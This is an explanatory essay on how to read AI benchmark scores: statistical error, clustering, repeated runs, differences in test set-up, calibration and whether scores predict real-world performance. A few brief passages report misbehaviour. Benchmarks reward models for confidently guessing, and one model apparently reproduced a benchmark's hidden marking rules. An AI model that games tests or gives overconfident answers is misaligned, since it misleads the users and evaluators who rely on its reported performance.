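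Counting how many tests each model wins doesn't show whether the differences are statistically significant. Miller illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions, but trails by 3.1 points on a coding test with 164 questions and by 2.7 points on a multilingual test with 2,500. Dreadnought wins two of the three tests, but only Galleon's lead in mathematics is statistically significant.

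### Related questions

The formulas so far assume that each question is a separate draw from the pool. But some tests ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may miss every question about it, so the test contains less information than its number of questions suggests.

Miller's example of a multilingual test has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each. If a model always got all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the 2,500 questions would be worth only 250, and the true standard error would be about 3.2 times the simple one (the square root of ten). For real Anthropic models it was 1.9 times as large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was three times as large. The corrected formula adds a term for questions in the same group, or cluster:

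clustered standard error = √(SE² + S ÷ n²)

SE is the simple standard error. To get S, we subtract the average score from each mark, multiply the two results for every pair of questions in the same cluster, add up the products and double the total. If marks within a cluster tend to be high or low together, S is positive and the interval widens.

Translated versions of MMLU need this correction if a tester pools the languages. HLE may also need a small correction. Its 2,500 questions come from nearly 1,000 contributors, so many share an author and may share a topic.

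### Repeated runs

Most systems choose each token with some randomness, so a model's score depends on which answers it happens to give as well as on which questions the test contains. If a tester runs every question K times and averages the marks:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question ÷ K) ÷ n

Repeating the benchmark reduces only the part of a score's variance that comes from the model changing its answers between runs. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Compared with a single run, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs cuts it by more than two-thirds.

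Miller calculates that on 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, two models run once each would have to differ by 13.2 points for a tester to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten runs each, the figure falls to 7.5 points, and by the same formula unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6. Models that score near 100% disagree less often than this example assumes, so smaller gaps between them are detectable.

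Testers also have to avoid counting repeats as new questions. Epoch AI's 16 runs on GPQA Diamond produce 3,168 answers. If these were all independent, a score of 55% would have a standard error of 0.9 points. Epoch AI reports a standard error of about 3 points for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with that score, because the runs repeat the same 198 questions.

Published error bars measure different things. Epoch AI's main chart shows one standard error either side of the score, roughly a 68% interval, while Scale AI gives 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, reports two kinds of 95% interval. One allows for the choice of tasks, and the other covers only the variation between five runs on the same tasks. The run-to-run interval shows whether the model would repeat its score on those tasks, but not how it would do on new ones.

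Some testers reduce randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next token. Scale AI sets it to zero for HLE where the model allows this. Miller advises against changing it just to reduce noise. At zero, a model that used to get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time would always get it right, and one that used to get it right 40% of the time would always get it wrong. This turns variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. The average score can also change. In one of Miller's examples, it rises from 67% to 75% even though the model itself is the same.

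### Differences in how testers run the model

A difference too large to be due to chance can still come from how the benchmark was run. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* compared four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond. Only some told the model to think step by step, and the programs' default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with the same program varied by about as much, so the prompts may have had no effect.

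Older models were more sensitive to prompt wording. When Wharton researchers tested GPT-4o models on GPQA Diamond in 2025, removing the formatting instructions lowered performance, while changes such as politeness had little overall effect.

The company that hosts an open model can affect its score more than the prompt does. Epoch AI ran the same models through different hosts and found that some hosts returned errors or cut replies short, which counted as wrong answers. gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA Diamond questions, and several hosts set a lower limit. Another host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so the model did equally well at all three effort levels.

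Reasoning effort can change a model's score by more than the difference between two models. Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an average of nine tests. It scores 58 at maximum effort but 35 at low effort, below the 36 that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scores at maximum. Going from low to maximum effort raises Opus's cost per task about tenfold, from $0.98 to $10.04. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score varies even more between effort settings, by 29 points.

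The index includes coding and office work, so these gaps may not carry over to HLE or GPQA. Scores also differ less between settings near the top of the range. In Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5 scores 54.9% at maximum effort and 54.4% at the "xhigh" setting. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% at maximum and 96.3% at xhigh, a difference of less than half a question.

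Tools also raise HLE scores by several points. Leaving out the questions with images can change a score too, but this is easier to miss. Artificial Analysis used only the 2,158 text questions for that leaderboard. A model that got 60% of those right and 40% of the 342 image questions would score 60% on the leaderboard and 57.3% on the full test.

Five models appear by name in two Scale AI lists from April 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* and *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*. Each model's two scores differ by about 0.3 points or less, but the models scored only 4% to 6%, which left little room for a larger gap.

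Changing the LLM judge can also reorder models. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026), two judges marked five models on a mathematics benchmark and produced different scores and rankings. Where the judges disagreed on sound questions, one of them, Omni-Judge, was wrong 96.4% of the time, and they disagreed more often on harder problems. Scale AI still marks HLE with o3-mini, which is much weaker than the current top models. The effect is probably smaller on HLE, because its short answers should be easier to compare than many mathematical ones.

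### The best of several attempts

Some testers give a model more than one attempt per question. They may then average the attempts, take a majority vote, or give credit if any attempt is right. The table shows two imaginary models that both average 60% over five attempts. The first has a 60% chance of getting each question right on any attempt, and the second always gets the same 60% of questions right.

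| Rule for a correct answer | 60% chance on every question | Same 60% always right |
|---|---|---|
| Average of single attempts | 60% | 60% |
| At least three of five right | 68% | 60% |
| At least one of five right | 99% | 60% |
| All five right | 8% | 60% |

Real models fall between these extremes. Counting a question as correct if any attempt is right raises scores especially on multiple-choice tests, where random guessing among four options would succeed within five tries on 76% of questions. A user could get results that match such a score only with a way to pick out the right attempt, such as running tests on a computer program.

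Requiring a model to answer consistently across repeated attempts lowers its score. In Wharton's tests, GPT-4o models did no better than random guessing on GPQA Diamond under the strictest scoring rules, but they beat it under looser ones. For a user who will ask each question once, the relevant score is the average of single attempts.

### Developers' own scores

Developers choose their own prompts, effort settings and number of attempts, so they could choose the ones that raise their models' scores. Epoch AI checked for this on GPQA Diamond by comparing published scores with its own runs for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

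| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
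| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It found no sign that developers had used majority voting to raise their scores. Mistral's published figure was a third party's result that the company had endorsed.

However, the significance test was lenient, as it could detect only gaps of about 4 to 6 points. Epoch AI's standard errors include the luck of which questions are in the test, but that luck largely cancels out because both sides used the same 198 questions, so the errors are too large for this comparison. The small differences between the scores are better evidence that the published scores were honest. Six of the seven self-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. Even that could be chance, since seven coin tosses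 split at least this unevenly about one time in eight.

The models date from 2023 to 2025. The comparison covers only one from each developer, so it leaves out the 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 65% in Anthropic's published results and 55% in Epoch AI's. Epoch AI attributes that gap to different test settings but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

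### Ranking models by their intervals

Scale AI's HLE leaderboard takes uncertainty into account when ranking models. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose 95% intervals lie entirely above its own. On the current page, the leading score is 54.80% ± 1.94, and the next five range from 46.50% to 44.32%. The leader's interval starts at 52.86%, above the intervals of all five. Those five intervals all overlap one another, so the five models share second place.

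This rule is stricter than an ordinary significance test. For two models scoring near 46% on HLE, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds about 3.9 points. A standard test for separate samples requires a gap of about 2.8 points, and a paired test requires about 2.0 if the models' marks have a correlation of 0.5. The rule therefore produces few false positives but misses some differences that a paired test could detect, perhaps including the 2.2-point gap between the top and bottom of the five models.

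Different ranks also don't always mean a clear difference in score. In Scale AI's August 2025 list, a model with 19.20% ranked second and one with 18.16% ranked third, although their confidence intervals overlapped. Their ranks differed because only the 18.16% model was clearly behind another model, which scored 21.64%.

### Details to match before comparing two scores

Published scores can differ by several points even for one model. Claude Fable 5 has 59.0% on HLE in Anthropic's closed-book results and 55.5% on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. Artificial Analysis used text-only questions and its own judging set-up, and listed the older Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Fable 5. Any of these could account for part of the 3.5 points. Before treating a gap between two models as real, a reader should check that these details match:

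| Detail | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Version and date | The original HLE and HLE-Rolling, whose September 2026 edition replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set |
| Questions used | Text-only questions and the full set |
| Tools | A closed-book run and a run with web search or code |
| Reasoning effort | Low and maximum, or a developer's default and the highest setting |
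| Attempts | An average of single attempts and a majority vote |
| Marking | Different judges, or different rules for replies in the wrong format |
| Prompt and host | The developer's own service and a third party that cuts long replies short |
| Error bars | One standard error and a 95% interval |

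## What general ability do the scores measure?

People often take a high GPQA score as a sign that a model is good at scientific reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports such a claim about a broad ability that nobody can measure directly. The idea comes from psychology, where no single survey question can show how open someone is to new experiences.

For GPQA to measure scientific reasoning, all of these conditions would have to hold:

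| Condition | What it means for GPQA |
|---|---|
| Clear definition | It is clear what counts as scientific reasoning, and whether recalling a known reaction does |
| Coverage (content validity) | The questions cover every important part of it, including designing experiments and judging evidence |
| No other route to the answer | Models can't score well through memory or clues in the options |
| Agreement with similar tests (convergent validity) | Models that do well on GPQA also do well on other tests of scientific reasoning |
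| Separation from other tests (discriminant validity) | GPQA scores follow those tests more closely than they follow, say, a history test |

GPQA doesn't meet the coverage condition, because four-option questions can't require a model to design an experiment. It is easier to defend as a test of how well a model solves hard, closed-ended problems in physics, chemistry and biology. Checking the last two conditions requires scores from many models on many benchmarks.

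### How benchmark makers justify their claims

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see how well their makers had supported claims about the abilities they measure. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522, and experts chose the final 445. For each benchmark, 29 experts then recorded how its makers had defined the ability, chosen the questions, scored the answers and interpreted the results.

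| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the test with others of a similar ability | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were for abilities whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. The percentages are approximate because the experts sometimes disagreed. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review doesn't cover GPQA or HLE, which appeared outside these six conferences.

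Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to test, measure only that ability, choose representative questions and acknowledge the limits of any questions they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse the models' errors and explain why the test measures what they say it does.

Bean and colleagues assess GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that its makers call useful for probing informal reasoning. A model can fail a GSM8K problem by misreading it or making an arithmetic slip, even if its reasoning is sound. The reviewers suggest letting models answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5 and having a program calculate the result. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that people who interpret it as a test of logical reasoning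 need to explain the connection. The same applies to anyone who interprets GPQA scores as a measure of scientific reasoning in general.

According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, a model with a high HLE score would have shown "expert-level performance" on questions whose answers can be checked, as well as knowledge of the latest science. The score alone would not mean that the model can do research autonomously or has artificial general intelligence. The paper says HLE tests structured academic problems, which differ from open-ended research and creative problem-solving.

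That describes the questions fairly, although "expert-level" is hard to establish without human scores. It leaves open whether models can do research. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematics itself is the evidence of research ability, and an HLE score would add little to it.

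### Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others

Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Even tests of quite different skills tend to rank models similarly, so GPQA probably meets the convergent condition.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated because both increase with age. One of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's data covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Correlations among models released in the same year could be much lower.

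The discriminant condition is harder to meet. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. In its summary, it reports a median correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, but it swaps the two figures in its notes on the analysis. Even if the summary is right, a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test.

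Researchers use factor analysis to look for hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce such correlations. With a single factor, the formula is:

score of a model on a test = (loading of the test × factor value of the model) + error

A test's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on the factor. If scores are standardized, the expected correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, if GPQA had a loading of 0.9 and a coding test had 0.8, their expected correlation would be 0.72. If GPQA and another science test were correlated much more strongly than the product of their loadings, that would be evidence of a separate ability in science.

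Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation. GPQA Diamond had the largest weight, 0.30, followed by a coding test with 0.29 and a mathematics test with 0.28. A GPQA score is therefore a good indicator of how a model compares with others overall, but these weights are not evidence that GPQA measures anything specific to science.

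Some models had not been tested on every benchmark, so the analysis filled in their missing scores using those of the most similar models. This may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

### Combining benchmarks into one number

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one estimate of a model's general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

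expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The table below uses real capability estimates from the paper and two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 4.

| Model | Estimated capability | Expected score, difficulty 2 | Expected score, difficulty 3 |
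|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 28% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 47% | 2% |
| o1, high effort | 2.28 | 75% | 5% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 2.65 | 93% | 20% |

The index combines tests of different difficulty, so it can compare models across a wider range of ability than either test could alone. The harder benchmark barely separates the three weaker models, and the easier one would soon stop separating models that are stronger than GPT-5.

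Researchers know only the scores, so they have to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program adjusted the estimates until the expected scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Because some models had been tested on several benchmarks, the program could place those benchmarks on the same scale.

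The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. For the public index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks, Epoch AI rescales the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean a model is 15% more capable than one with 130.

The ECI's formula assumes that models have a single general ability, so the ECI can't show that they do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification. They compared the scores the formula predicts with the real ones. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average.

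Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. Claude models tended to score higher than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several scored lower than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models scored higher than expected on GeoBench.

### One shared ability or many trained together

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the general factor. One underlying ability may improve a model's performance on everything, or many separate abilities may rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

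Epoch AI found a little evidence for separate abilities. Models scored high on the second-largest component, after the general one, if they were good at operating computers and completing multi-step tasks but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents, although the component was only borderline significant.

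Model size is another possible explanation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic, language and common-sense puzzles. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Parameter count explained about 47% of the differences between models on this factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is a stand-in for size.

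Kearns then included model size in the analysis and replaced the straight-line relationship between factors and scores with an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor disappeared, leaving three main factors that accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, reasoning with some feel for language, and keeping track of many steps.

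However, Kearns also tried the S-shaped curve without size and again found three main factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and including size seems to have made little difference. Size also explains only part of the agreement between tasks, whose average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of size. Kearns' combined model predicted scores on unseen tasks better than an existing method, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

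The study covers only multiple-choice puzzles and open models, so it can't show what determines the scores of leading closed models on GPQA or HLE. It does show that the number of general abilities researchers find can depend on the curve they choose. A single dominant factor is a useful summary of the scores, but it is weak evidence that models have something like general intelligence.

A model with a high GPQA score will probably do well on other widely used benchmarks, whether the scores reflect one shared ability or skills that developers built up separately. The distinction matters for tasks that developers haven't trained for, where a shared ability should still help but separate skills may not. Epoch AI suggests testing this with a new and unusual benchmark, but outsiders can't see a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it.

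### How confident a model is when it is wrong

Accuracy also leaves out whether a model gives any warning that an answer may be wrong. HLE measures this with calibration error. Testers group the answers by the confidence that the model stated, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group:

calibration error = √(sum over groups of (share of answers × gap²))

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 60% of the questions and gets 60% of those right, a gap of 30 points. It states 50% on the rest and gets 30% right, a gap of 20 points. Its calibration error is √(0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.2²), or about 26%.

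At HLE's launch, the models' calibration errors ranged from 73% to 89%. The table below includes later results from Scale AI's February 2026 list and the current leaderboard. The last column adds accuracy and calibration error. This sum is roughly the upper limit on a model's average confidence, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit on average confidence |
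|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 96% |
| Second place, current leaderboard | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |
| First place, current leaderboard | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 are about equally accurate, but Kimi's calibration error is 17 points higher. Someone who used the models' stated confidence to decide which answers to check would be worse off with Kimi, a difference that accuracy scores don't measure.

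A model's calibration error can fall because it is right more often, even if it is no more cautious. This alone may explain the current leader's lower error, since its figures are what we would expect from a model that states 94% confidence on every question, much like GPT-4o. The model in second place must state 67% confidence or less on average, so it is clearly more cautious than GPT-4o could have been with an error of 89%. Wrong official answers also raise every model's calibration error.

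A model can be well calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gets half the questions right and states 50% confidence on all of them has a calibration error of zero.

### Why ordinary marking rewards guessing

In 2025, OpenAI researchers argued that benchmarks encourage models to guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". Developers who want higher scores therefore have a reason to train models that always answer, and such models will also give users confident wrong answers.

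HLE's marking has this problem even though it records confidence. A reply with no answer counts as wrong, and Scale AI ranks models by accuracy, though it asks readers to consider calibration error too.

A penalty for wrong answers would change the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 mark, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) marks. A model with probability p of being right then expects to gain:

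p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its confidence is above t. With t at 75%, the model loses three marks for a wrong answer. The table compares two imaginary models on 100 questions.

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 62 |
| Declined | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong | 10 | 38 |
| Marks with no penalty | 60 | 62 |
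| Marks when a wrong answer costs 1 (t = 50%) | 50 | 24 |
| Marks when a wrong answer costs 3 (t = 75%) | 30 | −52 |

The guessing model scores higher under ordinary marking, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. How heavily wrong answers should be penalized depends on the use. Someone collecting ideas to check later may want every guess, while someone looking up a drug dose would want the model to answer only when it is very confident. One fixed penalty would suit only some users, so it would help to publish the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers separately.

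The argument explains why developers might favour guessing, but it doesn't show how much of models' overconfidence comes from benchmarks. The current HLE leaderboard suggests that the pressure to guess isn't overwhelming, since the second-ranked model has the lowest published calibration error.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

Hard questions also reveal little about how consistently a model handles simple ones. Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to measure this. Its 544 easy questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations. The variations change details such as the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

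The five best models, which scored 96% to 98% on a single try, got at least one of four answers right in every family. But their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated runs and all the variations in a family. The best of them, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

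Much of the fall for the best models comes from small error rates compounding over repeated answers. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The 85.8% is close to this, so it doesn't suggest that the models are much more erratic than their single-try scores imply.

Models also fail these questions more often than they fail easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues filtered the questions adversarially. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

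Still, the visual mistakes that make up most of the errors will be hard to remove, because extra reasoning helped far less with them than with text. A 3% error rate may be a minor nuisance to a person who reads every answer. But if each step of a 20-step automated process has an independent 97% chance of success, the process would finish without a mistake only 54% of the time.

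## Do the scores show which model is best for a particular task?

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts a model's performance on some other task that matters. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that a high benchmark score means little unless it gives a good estimate of performance on related real-world tasks, and that it rarely does. A score that predicts only large differences in performance is enough to rule out weak models, but choosing among the strongest models requires predicting small differences, which is much harder.

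### Ruling out weak models

Exam scores can rank a wide range of models fairly well. *TRUEBench* (2025) tests models as workplace assistants and ranks them in nearly the same order as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, with rank correlations above 0.9 across 24 or 31 models, depending on the benchmark. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the reply they prefer, was only 0.74. However, TRUEBench is itself a benchmark, so these figures relate exam scores to performance on simulated requests rather than to the quality of finished work.

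Other tasks are harder to predict. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four benchmarks of everyday common sense and their revised versions. They compared the scores with results on eight tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, such as recognising an indirect request. Scores on one benchmark, WinoGrande, correlated at 0.88 with scores on a task about characters who hold false beliefs. But for four of the other tasks, no positive correlation remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

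On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places, compared with 7.7 places for two random orderings of 23 models. The top three models on a benchmark were rarely the top three on a task.

These results probably understate what the benchmarks can predict, because some tasks had very few questions (one had 31), so chance errors would have weakened the correlations. The study also concerns common sense rather than academic knowledge, and Gevers and Daelemans used GPQA Diamond and three mathematics and logic subjects from MMLU-Redux only as controls. The MMLU-Redux scores also predicted results on the false-belief task, which is consistent with a general factor behind most benchmark scores.

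### Why the correlation shrinks among the best models

Even if exam scores and results on a particular task have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, that correlation can nearly disappear among the best few. The top models' exam scores are close together, while their results on the task still vary for reasons the exam doesn't measure. Similarly, height helps predict who can play professional basketball but is a poor guide to which professional is best, because nearly all of them are tall.

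Suppose the correlation across all models is r, and the exam scores of the top models are spread only u times as widely as those of all models. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation among the top models is:

r among the top models = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

| Spread of exam scores, compared with all models | Expected correlation with the job |
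|---|---|
| the same | 0.90 |
| half as wide | 0.72 |
| a fifth as wide | 0.38 |
| a tenth as wide | 0.20 |

Even these figures are optimistic for GPQA Diamond, where luck decides much of the order at the top.

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives an example of close scores that can hide large differences. Mercor, a company that works with experts to build tests for AI models, added 100 new tasks to BrowseComp, which tests how well models find information on the web.

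| Model | Original BrowseComp | Mercor's extended version | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% | 13.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% | 37.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.3% | 47.2% | 36.1 |

The five models' scores are within about 6 points of each other on the original test and spread over 26 points on the extended one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moves from third place to first. The new tasks may be harder, or the models may have learned some of the public questions in training. Either way, a user who chose by the original scores would have picked GPT-6 Sol, which trails Sonnet by almost 10 points on the extended test.

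### Nine tests with six different leaders

The best model changes from task to task. In Artificial Analysis's October 2026 results, six models each led at least one of the nine tests in the company's Intelligence Index.

| Test | What the model does | Weight in the index | Leader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | produces memos, presentations and spreadsheets | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1812 (a rating from head-to-head comparisons) |
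| AutomationBench-AA | completes workflows in business software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | answers questions about long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full | 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes the code of real projects | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | works on a computer's command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | carries out scientific research workflows | 15% | GPT-6 Astra | 63% |
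| CritPt v2, hard subset | solves research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra | 72% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | answers factual questions without inventing answers | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 |
| HLE-Diamond | answers expert exam questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, the leader on HLE-Diamond, also came first on two of the other eight tests. It wasn't necessarily a bad choice for the other six. On Terminal-Bench-Science, it scored 59%, four points behind GPT-6 Astra, a difference of about three of the 70 tasks. On the hard subset of CritPt, it scored 61%, 11 points behind.

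Chance accounts for some of the variety in top scorers. Small tests would put different models first even if several were equally good, and four of these nine tests have 100 tasks or fewer and report a percentage of tasks passed. But Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0 and scored 37% on the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond, 31 points below Claude Opus 5.5. Chance can't explain a gap that large. A user who discarded every model below 50% on HLE-Diamond would have discarded the top scorer on command-line work.

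It is less clear whether that would have been a mistake. The tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are public, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reproduced some of the benchmark's hidden marking rules. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, Artificial Analysis names a DeepSeek model as the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download), with 28%. It classes Kimi as open-weights elsewhere, so Kimi apparently scored 28% or less, at least 18 points behind Opus.

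But Kimi also did well on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of long professional tasks. It passed 43.4% of the 122 public tasks, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. The top six models are within about six tasks of each other, so the test does little to separate them.

### Why exam questions now count for little

HLE-Diamond and the short factual questions of AA-Omniscience together make up only a quarter of the index. Artificial Analysis designed the index to reflect how people use models today, increasingly by giving them tools and asking for finished work. It also moved 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are saturated, so they would add little to the index.

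With these weights, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46. Their 31-point gap on HLE-Diamond accounts for only 3.1 points of the 12-point difference, and their 25-point gap on Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for about 3.8. But the weights are a choice, and Artificial Analysis cautions that the index may not apply directly to every use. An accountant, for example, has little reason to give research physics a weight of 10%.

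Exam questions can still help explain why a model fails at a long practical task. Epoch AI points out that the failure doesn't reveal its own cause, which could be that the model can't reason through a problem it meets on the way. A reasoning test can check for that separately.

### Tests closer to particular jobs

A user can look for a public test that resembles the job. Mercor publishes four such leaderboards with margins of error:

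| Kind of work | Leader | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, law and consulting tasks with office software | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 75.5% ± 4.7 | Claude Opus 5.5, 73.5% ± 4.9 |
| Accounting | Claude Opus 5.5, 61.8% ± 4.0 | Claude Fable 5.1, 61.0% ± 3.7 |
| Software engineering | Claude Opus 5.5, 67.6% ± 5.9 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 66.4% ± 6.1 |
| Professional questions answered in a single reply | Muse Spark 1.2, 75.6% ± 2.3 | Muse Spark 1.3, 74.0% ± 2.3 |

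None of the four leads is larger than its margin of error, so these results are better for finding a group of suitable models than the single best one. The groups differ between lists. For example, Meta's Muse Spark models take three of the top five places for single replies and none on the other three lists.

Two sources also suggest that OpenAI's Astra models are relatively weak at software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their test of 206 tasks in 11 fields, but rate it poorly on software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 for software engineering, although GPT-6 Astra is ahead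 of it overall.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests built from real work. They expect rising scores to go with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that a model could do the whole job.

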